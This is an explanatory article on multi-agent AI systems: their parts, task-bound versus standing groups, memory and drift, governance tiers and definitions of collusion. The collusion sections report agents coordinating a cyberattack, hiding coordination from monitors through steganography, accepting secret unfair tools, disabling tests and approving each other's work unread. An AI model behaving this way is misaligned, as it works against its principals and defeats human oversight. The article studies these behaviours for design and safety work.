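# Organisational structure of multi-agent AI systems and their susceptibility to collusion and capture

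## How multi-agent AI systems are built

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others do or what information they have. An agent is a running instance of an AI model that has instructions, tools and some memory, and that acts over several steps. For example, it can search a company's files, change a line of code, run the program and respond to the result. Companies connect agents for much the same reasons that they put people in teams, because a job may be too large for one agent to handle or several parts of it can be done at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file system that both read and write.

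The builder of a multi-agent system has to decide how long a group of agents should last. A software company can create four agents for one repair and delete them the same afternoon (a task-bound group), or keep the same four working on its code for a year (a standing group). This choice may affect how well the agents coordinate and whether they collude, which means cooperating against their principal (the person or organisation whose instructions and interests they should serve). It may also affect how easily another party can capture the group, so that it continues to serve that party instead of the principal. Membership may matter less than what remains after the agents are deleted, such as the notes they wrote, the accounts they used and the model they ran on.

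### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and ordinary use does not change them. A provider can therefore run thousands of agents on the same set of weights.

A model alone only turns text into more text. Reid and colleagues distinguish two layers of ordinary software around it. The harness runs the agent's loop, in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action on a real computer system, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and services, such as a web search or a store of notes. They count a system as an agent only if it has this loop, which excludes a program that sends a document through a model once.

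At each step the model works from its weights and its context. The context is the text the model receives at that step: the developer's instructions, the task, messages from other agents, and the results of the tools it has used so far. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research assistant with a limit of 200,000 tokens. The system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan to an external store before the search began. Private memory is a store of past interactions that one agent keeps and can read later. A shared record is a store that several agents can read and write, whether or not its builders meant it for communication.

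Two agents can therefore run on the same weights and still know different things. If one coding agent opens a program's payment module and another opens its login module, both have the same general knowledge of programming from training, but only the first has the payment code in its context. The second can learn of that code only through a message, a file or its own search. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its helper agents, called subagents, separate contexts. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent starts without the history of the conversation that created it and returns only its result. The separation is incomplete because most subagents also load the project's standing instruction file when they start, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

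Much of the appeal of multi-agent systems comes from separate contexts, since each added agent gives the system more room to work in. In Anthropic's internal research test of 2025, a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 with helpers on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. However, multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The company also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, so part of the advantage may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

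### One job from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks four AI agents (a planner, two coders and a reviewer) to fix a billing program that charges some customers on the wrong date. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature for such teams, which is off by default. The mechanics in this example follow the feature's manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

The developer describes the fault to one Claude Code session, which becomes the team lead and, in this example, also does the planning. It is an orchestrator, the usual term for an agent or program that creates other agents, assigns their work and collects the results. At startup, the software created a membership file and a task list on the developer's machine. The lead reads the code, traces the fault to two modules and writes three tasks, one for each module and one for the review. It makes the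 review depend on the other two tasks so that no agent can claim it before they are finished.

Next the lead starts the other three agents, and Claude Code does not ask the developer to confirm the launch. Each new agent receives a name, a written assignment and its own context. The wording of the assignment matters a lot because the assignment contains most of the information the new agent has. Anthropic's engineers concluded from their research assistant that an assignment should state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. When the lead agent in that system wrote only a short line about a semiconductor shortage, one helper researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

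A role can also set an agent's permissions, through a definition file that lists the tools the agent may use. Anthropic's example of a code reviewer has three tools, for reading files, finding them by name and searching their text, so it cannot edit the program. It can still message the rest of the group. When a teammate runs inside the lead's terminal, Claude Code adds a tool for sending messages and, in sessions that have a task list, tools for creating and updating tasks, even if the definition file forbids them.

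The coders now claim their tasks, and a file lock stops both from taking the same one. Each edits its own module, and the edits and commands still go through Claude Code's permission prompts. If the first coder changes a date function that the second one uses, it can message the second coder without going through the lead. Claude Code writes the message into the second coder's mailbox, a text file on the same disk. The developer can open any agent's transcript and write to that agent directly. Anthropic advises against teams when several agents must edit the same file. Its simpler subagents, which report back to the agent that called them, can each work in a separate copy of the code.

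Once both coders have marked their tasks complete, the software releases the review task. The reviewer reads the changes and sends its remarks to the coders. The developer can also install a small program that runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task complete and can block the attempt, for instance because a test fails. When the work is done, the lead reports the result and asks each agent to shut down. An agent may agree, or it may refuse and give a reason. The developer then closes the session.

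| Part of the group | Where it sits during the job | After the session ends |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Messages | One mailbox file per agent, in the team's directory | Claude Code deletes the directory |
| Membership list | A configuration file in the same directory | Goes with the directory |
| Task list | A separate directory on the developer's machine | Stays, so that a resumed session finds its tasks, until a clean-up setting removes it |
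| Each agent's context | The running instance | Ends with the instance; saved transcripts stay until the same setting removes them |
| The repaired code | The project's files | Stays |
| Role definitions | Files in the project or in the developer's home directory | Stay, for any later group |
| Model weights | The provider's servers | Stay, and serve other agents |

A reviewer for next week's repair would be a new instance with a new context, but it could run on the same weights, start from the same definition file and read whatever the first group left in the code.

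### Common arrangements

The billing team is one of several patterns. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes three standard arrangements of agents within a single organisation. The arrangements differ in which agents can communicate with each other, how they divide goals, how and how often they exchange information, how specialised they are, and whether they persist and retain memory.

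In the first arrangement, a central orchestrator splits a job into parts, assigns them to specialised delegates and combines their results. Communication runs between the orchestrator and each delegate, and the delegates generally do not see the whole task. Anthropic's 2025 research assistant closely followed this arrangement. Its orchestrator waited for each set of delegates to finish and could not steer them while they ran, and the delegates could not coordinate with one another.

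The agents in a collaborative swarm share one high-level goal and have no central coordinator. They communicate often and in all directions, and decide among themselves how to divide the work and combine the results. The report's examples include a swarm that forecasts threats from geopolitical, technical and legal angles. A developer can assign each agent's speciality by hand, or a program can assemble the swarm by using the shared goal to write a role description for each agent.

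Each agent in a distributed autonomous task force has a lasting task. One might handle human resources, another finance and a third IT support. The agents exchange information less often than those in a swarm, but the exchanges matter when a job involves several departments, such as when a new employee needs both a payroll entry and a computer account. They start without a full picture of the network and have to discover one another as they work. Only this structure requires persistent agents by definition. Orchestrated systems and swarms can either keep their agents or replace them after every job.

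Real systems mix these types. The billing team has a lead that assigns work, as in the first arrangement, but its members can also claim tasks and message each other, as in a swarm. Elaborate groups of agents were still uncommon in business in mid-2026, at least among the marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that the Gradient Institute consulted for its later report. Commercial coding products did create worker agents to do sub-tasks in parallel. Elsewhere, organisations mostly had several agents that they hadn't deliberately connected but that could interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Customer-facing systems often passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, with only one agent active at a time.

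The study of such arrangements is much older than language models. Around 1980 researchers called the field distributed problem solving, which *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defined as cooperation among loosely connected problem solvers without central control. Its best-known scheme is the contract net, introduced in *The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) and specified message by message in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). A node (a processor in a network) that has a task announces it to the others, stating who may bid, what a bid should contain and the deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. The announcing node then awards the contract and becomes its manager, and the winner becomes the contractor, who may split the task and subcontract the parts in the same way. These roles apply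 only to that contract. Any node can take either role, and a node often manages one contract while it works on another. The relation ends with the contractor's final report, or earlier if the manager sends a termination message. In Smith's simulation, processing nodes used the protocol to recruit sensors for a map of vehicle traffic. This was an early task-bound arrangement, although the machines remained after each contract ended and went on to the next announcement. The nodes shared no memory, but a manager could address an announcement to selected nodes. Smith noted that it might infer which ones were suitable from their earlier responses, so some information from earlier contracts could carry over.

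### Who governs the agents

None of these arrangements determines who has authority over the agents. In a 2026 report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sorted deployments on that basis into three tiers, defined by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, sets their objectives and permissions, and can inspect or stop any of them. An internal help desk and the billing team are both examples. Renting the model from an outside company does not change the tier, because the organisation and its supplier then count as joint deployers of one agent.

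Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules. For example, one company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because a shared framework connects the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems. Each organisation still governs its own agents, but none can control the whole system.

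Open environments have no central authority, and distrust is the default between agents that meet there. An organisation can respond by restricting its agent to a few tools and narrow goals. It can also have the agent deal only with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. This second approach requires identity registers and reputation systems, which were not yet widely established when their report came out.

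An organisation's tier depends on its deployment decisions, whatever its technical ability, and it can misjudge which tier it is in. A customer service system built for human callers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer has their own agent make the call. The billing team could also change tier without any change to its mailboxes or task list. If the company lets a partner's agents work on the same code under an agreement, the system becomes federated. If it publishes the code and accepts repairs from agents it knows nothing about, the environment becomes open, and the company can shut down only its own four agents.

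## Task-bound and standing groups

A task-bound group is created for one task and dissolved when that task ends. A standing group has roles or members that continue across tasks. Both definitions depend on where one task stops and the next begins. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by its objective, however long the work takes. A "long-horizon" task may run for many hours but has a single objective and ends with it. A "long-lived setting" spans many objectives, because users, files, rules and earlier decisions continue to affect later work. The billing team would therefore still be task-bound if its repair took three weeks. It would become a standing group if the company gave the same four agents a second fault to fix, even if each repair took ten minutes.

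### Formation, persistence and dissolution

When a group is formed, someone decides which roles the job needs and fills them. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of doing this. An orchestrator can create "virtual participants" for the task, give each a short role description, and discard them afterwards. The paper's example is OpenAI's Swarm framework, in which an agent consists of a prompt and some tools and has no identity beyond the run. The alternative is a team of "persistent collaborators" that exist before the task arrives.

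SemaClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents from the Chinese appliance maker Midea, uses persistent collaborators. Each agent has a folder on the user's disk containing a persona description, an index of lasting memories, and daily conversation logs kept for 50 days. When a job arrives, the orchestrator reads the list of registered agents, splits the job into subtasks and assigns each one to an agent by name. The software then looks up each name by exact match.

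A task-bound group lasts as long as its task. A standing group also has idle periods, when its agents may exist only as files, and whatever they will need next must be saved. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of files and programs that gives Claude Code teams this continuity. A team lead can "bench" an agent, taking it offline but keeping its notes so that it can be woken later by name.

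Disbanding a group of agents seldom removes everything at once. A developer who resumes a Claude Code session gets back the lead and the task list but not the teammates, which stopped when the session ended. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, closes its helper agents when they finish and keeps only the reusable definitions. Before version 2.1.178, Claude Code also left entries for teammates that had stopped in the membership file, where they interfered with the next team.

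### What can outlast a task

Seven things can remain when a task is over, and each passes on something different.

| What remains | What the next task gets from it | What ends it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Members | The same running agents, with whatever is in their contexts | The process stops |
| Roles | A job description, sometimes with duties and permissions | Someone deletes or rewrites the description |
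| Private memory | What one agent did and learned | Someone wipes that agent's store |
| Shared records | Anything a member wrote where others can read it, including the finished work | Someone clears every common store |
| Credentials | The power to act on a system | They expire, or the system's owner revokes them |
| Identities | Recognition by others, and with it a reputation | The agent takes a name that no one can connect with the old one |
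| Model weights | General abilities and tendencies from training | The developer switches to another model |

Each component of a group can therefore be standing or task-bound separately. A component is standing if it carries over from one task to the next. In SemaClaw the agents and their memories carry over, but the orchestrator makes a new plan for every job. Claude Code's subagents normally end when their work does, but a developer can give one a memory folder that persists across conversations. That subagent is still task-bound, although its private memory is standing. Permissions in a Claude Code team can change when a new agent takes over a role, because a teammate inherits its permission mode from the lead's current session, not from the agent that held the role before.

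An organisation can persist after all its members have gone. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a persistent organisation as a system of several members that stores its learned rules and responsibilities outside any member's history, so that they can stay in force when members change. The paper sorts what such an organisation holds into member-local state (private memory, workspace and experience), shared work (code, documents, tasks and messages) and protocols (learned rules and the roles responsible for following them).

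Fixed model weights and unedited role descriptions make next month's team resemble this month's without passing on anything this month's team learned. Memories and shared records do pass on experience. A credential gives its holder power even if the holder knows nothing about the earlier task. A developer who claims to have reset a team may have removed only its members and left these other components in place.

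### Hard cases

Suppose the company deletes the billing team after its repair, then creates four new agents next week and has them read the notes the old ones left. Agent Team Work Zone works this way. Each agent records its role, current objective, decisions, open questions and commitments in a folder called a "workstation". After a restart, one command creates new agents and instructs each to read its predecessor's folder. Wang calls this reconstruction, as opposed to keeping a live process running. The new agents take over the old team's roles, private memory and shared records.

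How much the newcomers inherit depends on who wrote the notes and what information the writer had. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a test in artificial worlds where the experimenters knew what an agent ought to hand over. All six models lost information when an agent's short account replaced its experience. A chain of eight agents got as far as a single agent did in about four "lives". Notes written by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss. Developers should therefore keep the full record as well as the summary if they want continuity, and delete both if they want a clean break.

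A role can also keep its name when the agent holding it is wiped. Du and colleagues' system clears a replaced member's private memory, workspace, commitments, accumulated experience and list of messages read, but the newcomer must still perform the role's duties. The group's roles are then standing, while that agent's private memory is task-bound. If the newcomer also keeps the old agent's name, the other agents may not know about the replacement. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether agents continue to collude after the reward for it stops and one partner is replaced. In the main version of the experiment, the experimenters gave the wiped newcomer its predecessor's name and told neither agent about the swap.

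The reverse happens when the holder stays but gradually changes. Zhu and colleagues describe a code reviewer whose persona document drifts, through many small edits, towards that of a general assistant. It is still listed as "code-reviewer", so the exact-match lookup succeeds and the orchestrator keeps sending it code. Zhu and colleagues had no mechanism for detecting this. An unchanged name is weak evidence that an agent's memory or behaviour is unchanged.

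Now suppose the company keeps the four agents and their memories but gives them new names. To an outsider they are a new group with no reputation. They still remember everything they learned about working together, although each may struggle to work out which colleague is which. The group's membership is standing, but its members' identities are task-bound. Wang found an accidental version of this problem in older releases of Claude Code. The membership file kept the entry of a teammate that had stopped running, so restarting that teammate under its old name produced a second name ending in "-2". In the current release, a program uses the first part of an agent's name to find its workstation and remind it to save its work. If the name lacks the expected prefix and also occurs in another team, neither agent with that name gets the reminder.

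The last case is a group of fresh instances of one model, with no notes, roles or names from an earlier group. Neither roles nor members continue, so this is a new group. If sharing a model were enough to continue a group, every team that ran on the same commercial model would belong to one standing group. Shared weights may still let instances coordinate without a common past. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 times, with no memory, to pick one of ten letters in a game that rewards two players for making the same choice. Its picks were spread almost evenly, so two fresh instances would match only about one time in ten.

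Shared memory had a much larger effect than shared weights. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 decisions from later in the game and showed the same histories to models from two other companies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. Different models with the same history agreed far more often than copies of one model with no history. The result depends on the choice of letters, which the experimenters had checked for strong built-in preferences. On a question where training favours one answer, copies with no history could agree from the start.

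### What lasting groups gain

Zhu and colleagues argue that persistent agents become better specialists; for example, a reviewer that has handled dozens of code reviews can search its own history of them. They call their commitment to persistent agents a working bet. They also suggest a hybrid, which they have not yet tried, in which a permanent core of specialists takes on temporary helpers for particular jobs. The designer would have to decide what, if anything, the helpers may write to persistent memory.

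The gain could come from the agents' own memories or from rules that the group keeps outside them. In Relic, a system built by Du and colleagues, teams of coding agents write their own working rules, which are kept outside the agents. If one agent keeps changing an interface (the agreed form in which two parts of a program exchange data) and breaking a colleague's code, a member can propose a rule that cites the visible problem. The proposal needs at least two supporters, two different approvers and a review period, though the software can supply missing approvals once the proposal has been pending for 24 steps. An adopted rule states what triggers it, which roles are responsible, what evidence they must provide and what happens if they do not.

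Relic then builds the rule into the program that runs the agents. The program can move a review up the list of possible actions or block a change that arrives without a current test, no matter which agent holds the reviewer's role. In one run, an agent proposed a rule on interface reviews at step 12, and the team adopted it at step 21 and amended it twice. By the end of the run, at step 336, the program had enforced the rule 211 times on 12 proposed changes.

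Du and colleagues compared four arrangements on ten software jobs. They ran each arrangement three times on each job with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 360 runs. They grouped related acceptance tests into "contracts" and counted a contract as complete only if the main version of the code passed every test in it. They hid some tests from the agents.

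| Arrangement | Complete contracts | Hidden tests passed | Tokens per run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 8.2% | 6.9% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 8.2% | 45.2 million |
| Eight agents, with software that scores their possible actions | 14.1% | 9.6% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with learned rules (Relic) | 19.8% | 17.3% | 7.3 million |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the rules. The rules raised the share of complete contracts by 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.6), but teams with them used about 70% more tokens. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal spending for two of the models, and the advantage was 7.5 points. Most of the rules that came into regular use concerned reviews, releases and evidence, which govern how one agent's finished work enters the shared product. In a matched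 example, the eight-agent team with peer review accepted 168 code changes from its members but merged only two batches into the main version. The Relic team accepted 118 and merged 76.

Part of this benefit only makes up for what is lost by dividing the work. On 47 pairs of related programming features, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed both features in 26 pairs. Two ordinary agents with one feature each completed 13 pairs, and two agents under Relic completed 28. The rules more than made up for the loss from splitting the work, but the two agents did only slightly better than one agent working alone.

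Du and colleagues also tested the rules separately from the agents who wrote them, by giving new software jobs to teams of fresh GPT-5.6 Terra agents that received none of the earlier teams' code or private histories. Teams without inherited rules passed 25.4% of the behavioural tests, teams given the earlier rules as text passed 34.6%, and teams given the same rules both as text and built into the software passed 41.2%. The 6.5-point difference between the last two groups is quite uncertain in size (interval 0.7 to 15.6). The advantage of built-in rules over no rules was clearer, at 15.8 points (interval 9.2 to 31.8).

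This is good evidence that a group can keep much of its ability to coordinate while losing every member, at least in software work. But all the teams in the experiment had fresh members, so it doesn't show how much the old agents' private memories would have added, which is the gain SemaClaw's design relies on. Du and colleagues also point out that stronger enforcement makes the quality of the rules more important, since it would bind newcomers to bad rules as firmly as to good ones.

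Evidence on agents' memories is more mixed. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested a memory system for teams that work through long sequences of tasks. The system usually improved the finished work, but its effect on coordination varied with the model and the kind of task. With Qwen3-Next-80B, memory raised the task score on research jobs by 10.67 points but lowered the coordination score enough to slightly reduce the combined average.

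Memory can also change how agents treat one another. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid for time, with memory that lasted for one round of negotiation, one task or several tasks. They needed memory to form coalitions or return favours, and they offered to do so only when they could infer a long-term benefit. Some of these relationships ended in bidding wars, and the average time the agents requested rose from one task to the next. Members of a standing group have a reason to cooperate, but they also gain experience of how to get more for themselves.

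### Upkeep, stale memory and drift

A standing group needs maintenance that a task-bound group doesn't. Zhu and colleagues mention maintaining folders and memories. Wang gives a more detailed account, based on using Agent Team Work Zone for real projects, including its own development. After a restart, a lead would message teammates that no longer existed. Wang fixed this by counting a teammate as alive only if it answers a new message in the current session, since an old entry in a file doesn't show that the teammate still exists. Agents also lost unsaved work when a session stopped abruptly. If an agent last saved its notes 15 or more minutes ago, a program now prompts it to save before it goes idle.

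Other faults were administrative. When a message had several recipients, each left the filing to the others and finished messages piled up, so Wang made the sender responsible. One lead reorganised a teammate's files without being asked. Ordinary teammates never received the team's written work rules because their folders had no copy. Wang gives no measurements, so the list shows what kinds of upkeep can arise but not how often. Several of the faults, such as confusing a dead agent with a live one, can occur only when a group is meant to survive an interruption.

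Memories that were accurate when an agent stored them can become outdated. A procedure that once worked may fail after a software update, and Dou and colleagues note that the agent may not find out until a later task goes wrong. *TRACE* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an agent returns to a workspace that others have changed. Its method checks each old memory against the current task and the current state of the workspace before the agent can use it.

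Updating memory carelessly can do as much harm as not updating it. *Mem++* (2026) gives the example of a memory system that resolves conflicts by overwriting. If a team approves one plan and someone later proposes another, the system replaces the approved plan with the proposal, and no one can retrieve the original decision. Overwriting suits an assistant whose only user has changed their mind. But organisations often keep records to show who decided what and when, so *Mem++* keeps both entries.

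Drift is a slower kind of damage, in which memory or behaviour unintentionally moves away from its starting point. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces one form to repeated summarising. Each summary loses some detail, and the next summary starts from what is left. This can make a mild preference stronger or weaker. An agent can also learn a convoluted workaround for a simple operation, store it as the normal procedure and never look for a better one. The paper proposes measuring drift as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and of a reference record known to be true. An organisation can do this only if it has kept such a record. *Agent Drift* (2026) adds coordination drift, a form specific to groups, in which agents become worse at reaching agreement.

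Regular deletion would limit all of this, but it would also remove the experience that made the group worth keeping. Relic suggests a compromise in which a team clears private histories but keeps a small set of explicit rules drawn from them, which its members can inspect, revise and retire.

### Memory and agreement on conventions

A long memory can also make it harder for a group to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested this with conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work as long as everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. In each run, 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash played a naming game. Every round, the program picked two linked agents at random, and both chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A run lasted 1,600 rounds, so each agent played about 200 times.

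The experiment varied the agents' memory and the network connecting them. Before each choice, an agent saw its last two, five or ten interactions, with its own letter, its partner's letter and the outcome. The entries did not name the partner, so agents could not recognise each other. Each agent had links to exactly three others, in one of eight network patterns. In the four patterns that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, the links ran across the whole group and any agent was only a few steps from any other. In the four they call centralised, the paths were longer and many agents were in tight clusters, which a few agents connected. There were 18 runs for each combination of network pattern and memory length, 432 in total.

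Longer memory reduced agreement between pairs, especially in the decentralised networks. The table shows the share of meetings in which both agents chose the same letter, over the last 50 rounds.

| Network | Memory of two | Memory of five | Memory of ten |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Decentralised | 99.6% | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 94.2% | 90.6% | 89.1% |

The agents' way of choosing helps to explain this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two standard models of learning. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats whatever has paid off best for it. In fictitious play, a player predicts what its partner will do from what partners have done recently, and responds to that. If *b* is the share of remembered partners who chose a given letter, the expected payoff from choosing it is

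100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50,

so the best choice is simply the letter that partners have used most. Fictitious play fitted the agents better at every memory length. An agent that followed it exactly, and remembered ten partners who all chose M, would have to meet six in a row who chose P before P became the better choice. With a memory of two, it would need only two such meetings. Long memories therefore keep old conventions in play after the neighbours have moved on.

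If two clusters settle on different letters, most meetings will still succeed because most take place within a cluster. To measure agreement across the whole group, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert therefore counted how many letters were still in use at the end. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and more remained in centralised networks than in decentralised ones at every memory length.

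Increasing agents' memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly but centralised networks settle faster. A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use never again rose more than half a letter above its final average. Raising memory from two to ten lengthened the settling time from 419 rounds to 615 in decentralised networks, and cut it from 926 rounds to 190 in centralised ones. With little memory, an agent in a cluster probably forgot its neighbours' choices too soon to commit to any one letter. With more memory, it committed quickly to the letter common in its cluster, so the group as a whole reached a lasting split sooner.

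In all eight networks, the agents that bridged clusters did worst, matching less often than other agents as they met partners with different habits. Longer memory increased their disadvantage by more than a third, since they remembered more of the conflicting choices. Agents with tightly connected neighbours did better than average, and longer memory increased their advantage.

A company that checked only whether pairs of agents in a standing group worked well together could see nearly nine in ten exchanges succeed and miss that two departments had adopted incompatible conventions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert advise designers to choose memory length and network structure together. Long memory in a clustered network suits fast local work, but a group that needs one common standard may do better with short memory and links across the whole group.

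The advice comes from a small, simple game. Apart from the 240 sampled decisions, all the agents ran on a single model, already old by 2026, and answered without written reasoning. Membership never changed, so the experiment did not test whether a newcomer would adopt the local letter or disrupt its use. The agents also had no reason to prefer one letter to another, whereas in the billing program one date format may be correct and another wrong. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert leave open whether groups would split in the same way when some conventions are better than others.

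## What counts as collusion between agents

When 16 agents in a naming game all settle on one letter, they do what the experimenters hoped. Two coding agents that settle on approving each other's changes without reading them have coordinated equally well, but at the expense of the company they work for. Researchers disagree about what makes the second case collusion, and even ordinary examples count as collusion under some of their definitions but not others.

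### Rival definitions

The broadest definition of collusion is undesirable cooperation, which leaves open who decides what is undesirable. Some critics conclude that the word just means cooperation the speaker dislikes. When companies agree to keep prices high, they solve a coordination problem for themselves, but their customers call it a cartel. Developers likewise train agents to divide up large coding jobs, then object when the agents use the same skills to raise a score in ways nobody wanted. If wanted and unwanted cooperation look so alike, it may be hard to train agents to do one without the other.

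The definition of collusion needs a standard from outside the agents' behaviour, as its critics say, but that standard doesn't have to be one person's taste. Most people would call it collusion if two friends planned a robbery, but fair competition if they improved a business plan, even if the better plan ruined a competitor. A law or a written instruction can set the standard before anyone acts, so that observers with different tastes can still agree on whether the agents violated it.

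In its dictionary sense, collusion is a secret agreement. One test is whether the agents would willingly tell an outsider what they are doing. This definition excludes agents that do harm together in the open. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack through a message board that nobody had meant them to have. Many people called this collusion, although investigators found few signs that the agents were hiding from humans. Secrecy is a useful warning sign only while people can stop the plans they discover, because agents that nobody could stop would have no need to hide.

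In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a formal definition for games in which each player sees only part of the situation. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, apply it in terms of utility, a number for how well an agent does. Let *C* be a group of agents, π the way everyone behaves without the group's coordination, and π′ the way they behave with it. The group colludes if

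*U*ⱼ(π′) > *U*ⱼ(π) for each agent *j* in *C*, and *U*ᵢ(π′) < *U*ᵢ(π) for each agent *i* outside *C*.

In words, the members gain and the others lose. An auditor can check this without knowing whether the agents had a plan or kept it secret, but must first choose the baseline π and decide whose utility to count.

*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* instead defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents.

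Four cases show where these definitions differ. In the first, sellers fix prices. In the second, friends secretly plan a birthday party. In the third, a monitoring agent sees a coding agent disable a test and reports it to a person. In the fourth, several agents take an exam and post their answers in a file that the examiner can read.

| Definition | Price fixing | Surprise party | Monitor reports an agent | Openly shared answers |
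| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Undesirable cooperation | Yes for buyers, no for the sellers | Only if the guest of honour hates it | No for the company, yes from the agent's side | Depends on what the examiner wanted |
| Secret agreement | Yes, if the sellers hide it | Yes | Only if they hide the reporting | No |
| Members gain, others lose | Yes | No, if the guest enjoys it | Yes, if the agent's losses matter | Yes, if the examiner's losses matter |
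| Failure in an assigned role | Depends on the sellers' instructions | No, as nobody has a role | No | Yes, if each agent had to work alone |

The monitor is the hardest case for the utility definition. When the monitor reports the coding agent to the person, those two do better and the coding agent does worse, so this counts as collusion unless the definition rules out the agent as a possible victim. A definition based on roles avoids this problem, because a monitor that reports is doing its job and one that stays silent for the coding agent's sake is not. However, this definition works only if the roles are clearly assigned and legitimate. Two sales agents whose employers tell them to fix prices are both keeping to their roles, so the definition would not count them as colluding.

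### Explicit and tacit coordination

Agents can coordinate explicitly, by exchanging messages or obeying a leader, or tacitly, by responding to one another's behaviour and to shared incentives. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) count both as collusion, provided that the agents coordinate secretly, depart from the system designer's rules and benefit at others' expense.

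Pricing is the standard example of tacit coordination. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) compares what sellers do with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The sellers collude if they earn more than they would in that equilibrium, keep this up by punishing any seller that deviates, and leave a third party worse off. Let *w* be the third party's welfare in one period, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, reduce the weight of later periods. The third party's total welfare is

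*W* = *w*₁ + δ*w*₂ + δ²*w*₃ + …

and collusion requires *W* to be lower than it would be in the equilibrium. Sellers can meet these conditions without exchanging a word. Simple programs that learn by trial and error which price pays best can end up charging high prices and retaliating when one of them undercuts the others.

This definition suits a market that runs for months. It would exclude a group that forms for one task, shares test answers once and dissolves, because no member punishes another.

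Tacit coordination leaves little evidence in messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried to detect collusion from activity inside the models. In one test environment, where nobody had told the agents to collude, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. But an episode with no visible coordination may still involve explicit messages, because agents can disguise them through steganography. In Rose and colleagues' blackjack task, agents passed on a card count through ordinary-looking public signals, and AI judges reading the transcripts could not identify the colluding games unless they had seen examples.

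### Ability and tendency

Telling agents to collude shows only whether they can, so an experimenter who wants to know whether they tend to must give them an opportunity and leave the choice to them. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents in four-player games a secret tool, either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint for the pair. They told the agents plainly that the tool was unfair to the other players. It worked only if the chosen partner also accepted, and there was no penalty for refusing.

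Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them. But when the offer was worded neutrally and didn't mention the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of cases and the hint in 90%, while Claude accepted the channel in 100% and the hint in 49%. Four newer models also accepted the neutrally worded tools. Claude had refused even fair tools that every player could use, so its original refusals are weak evidence that it was objecting to the unfairness.

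The instructions to win explain only some of this behaviour. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) behaved as before. A model's willingness to accept also doesn't guarantee an alliance. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude as its partner for the hint, and Claude refused, so only 3% of those offers led to a working tool.

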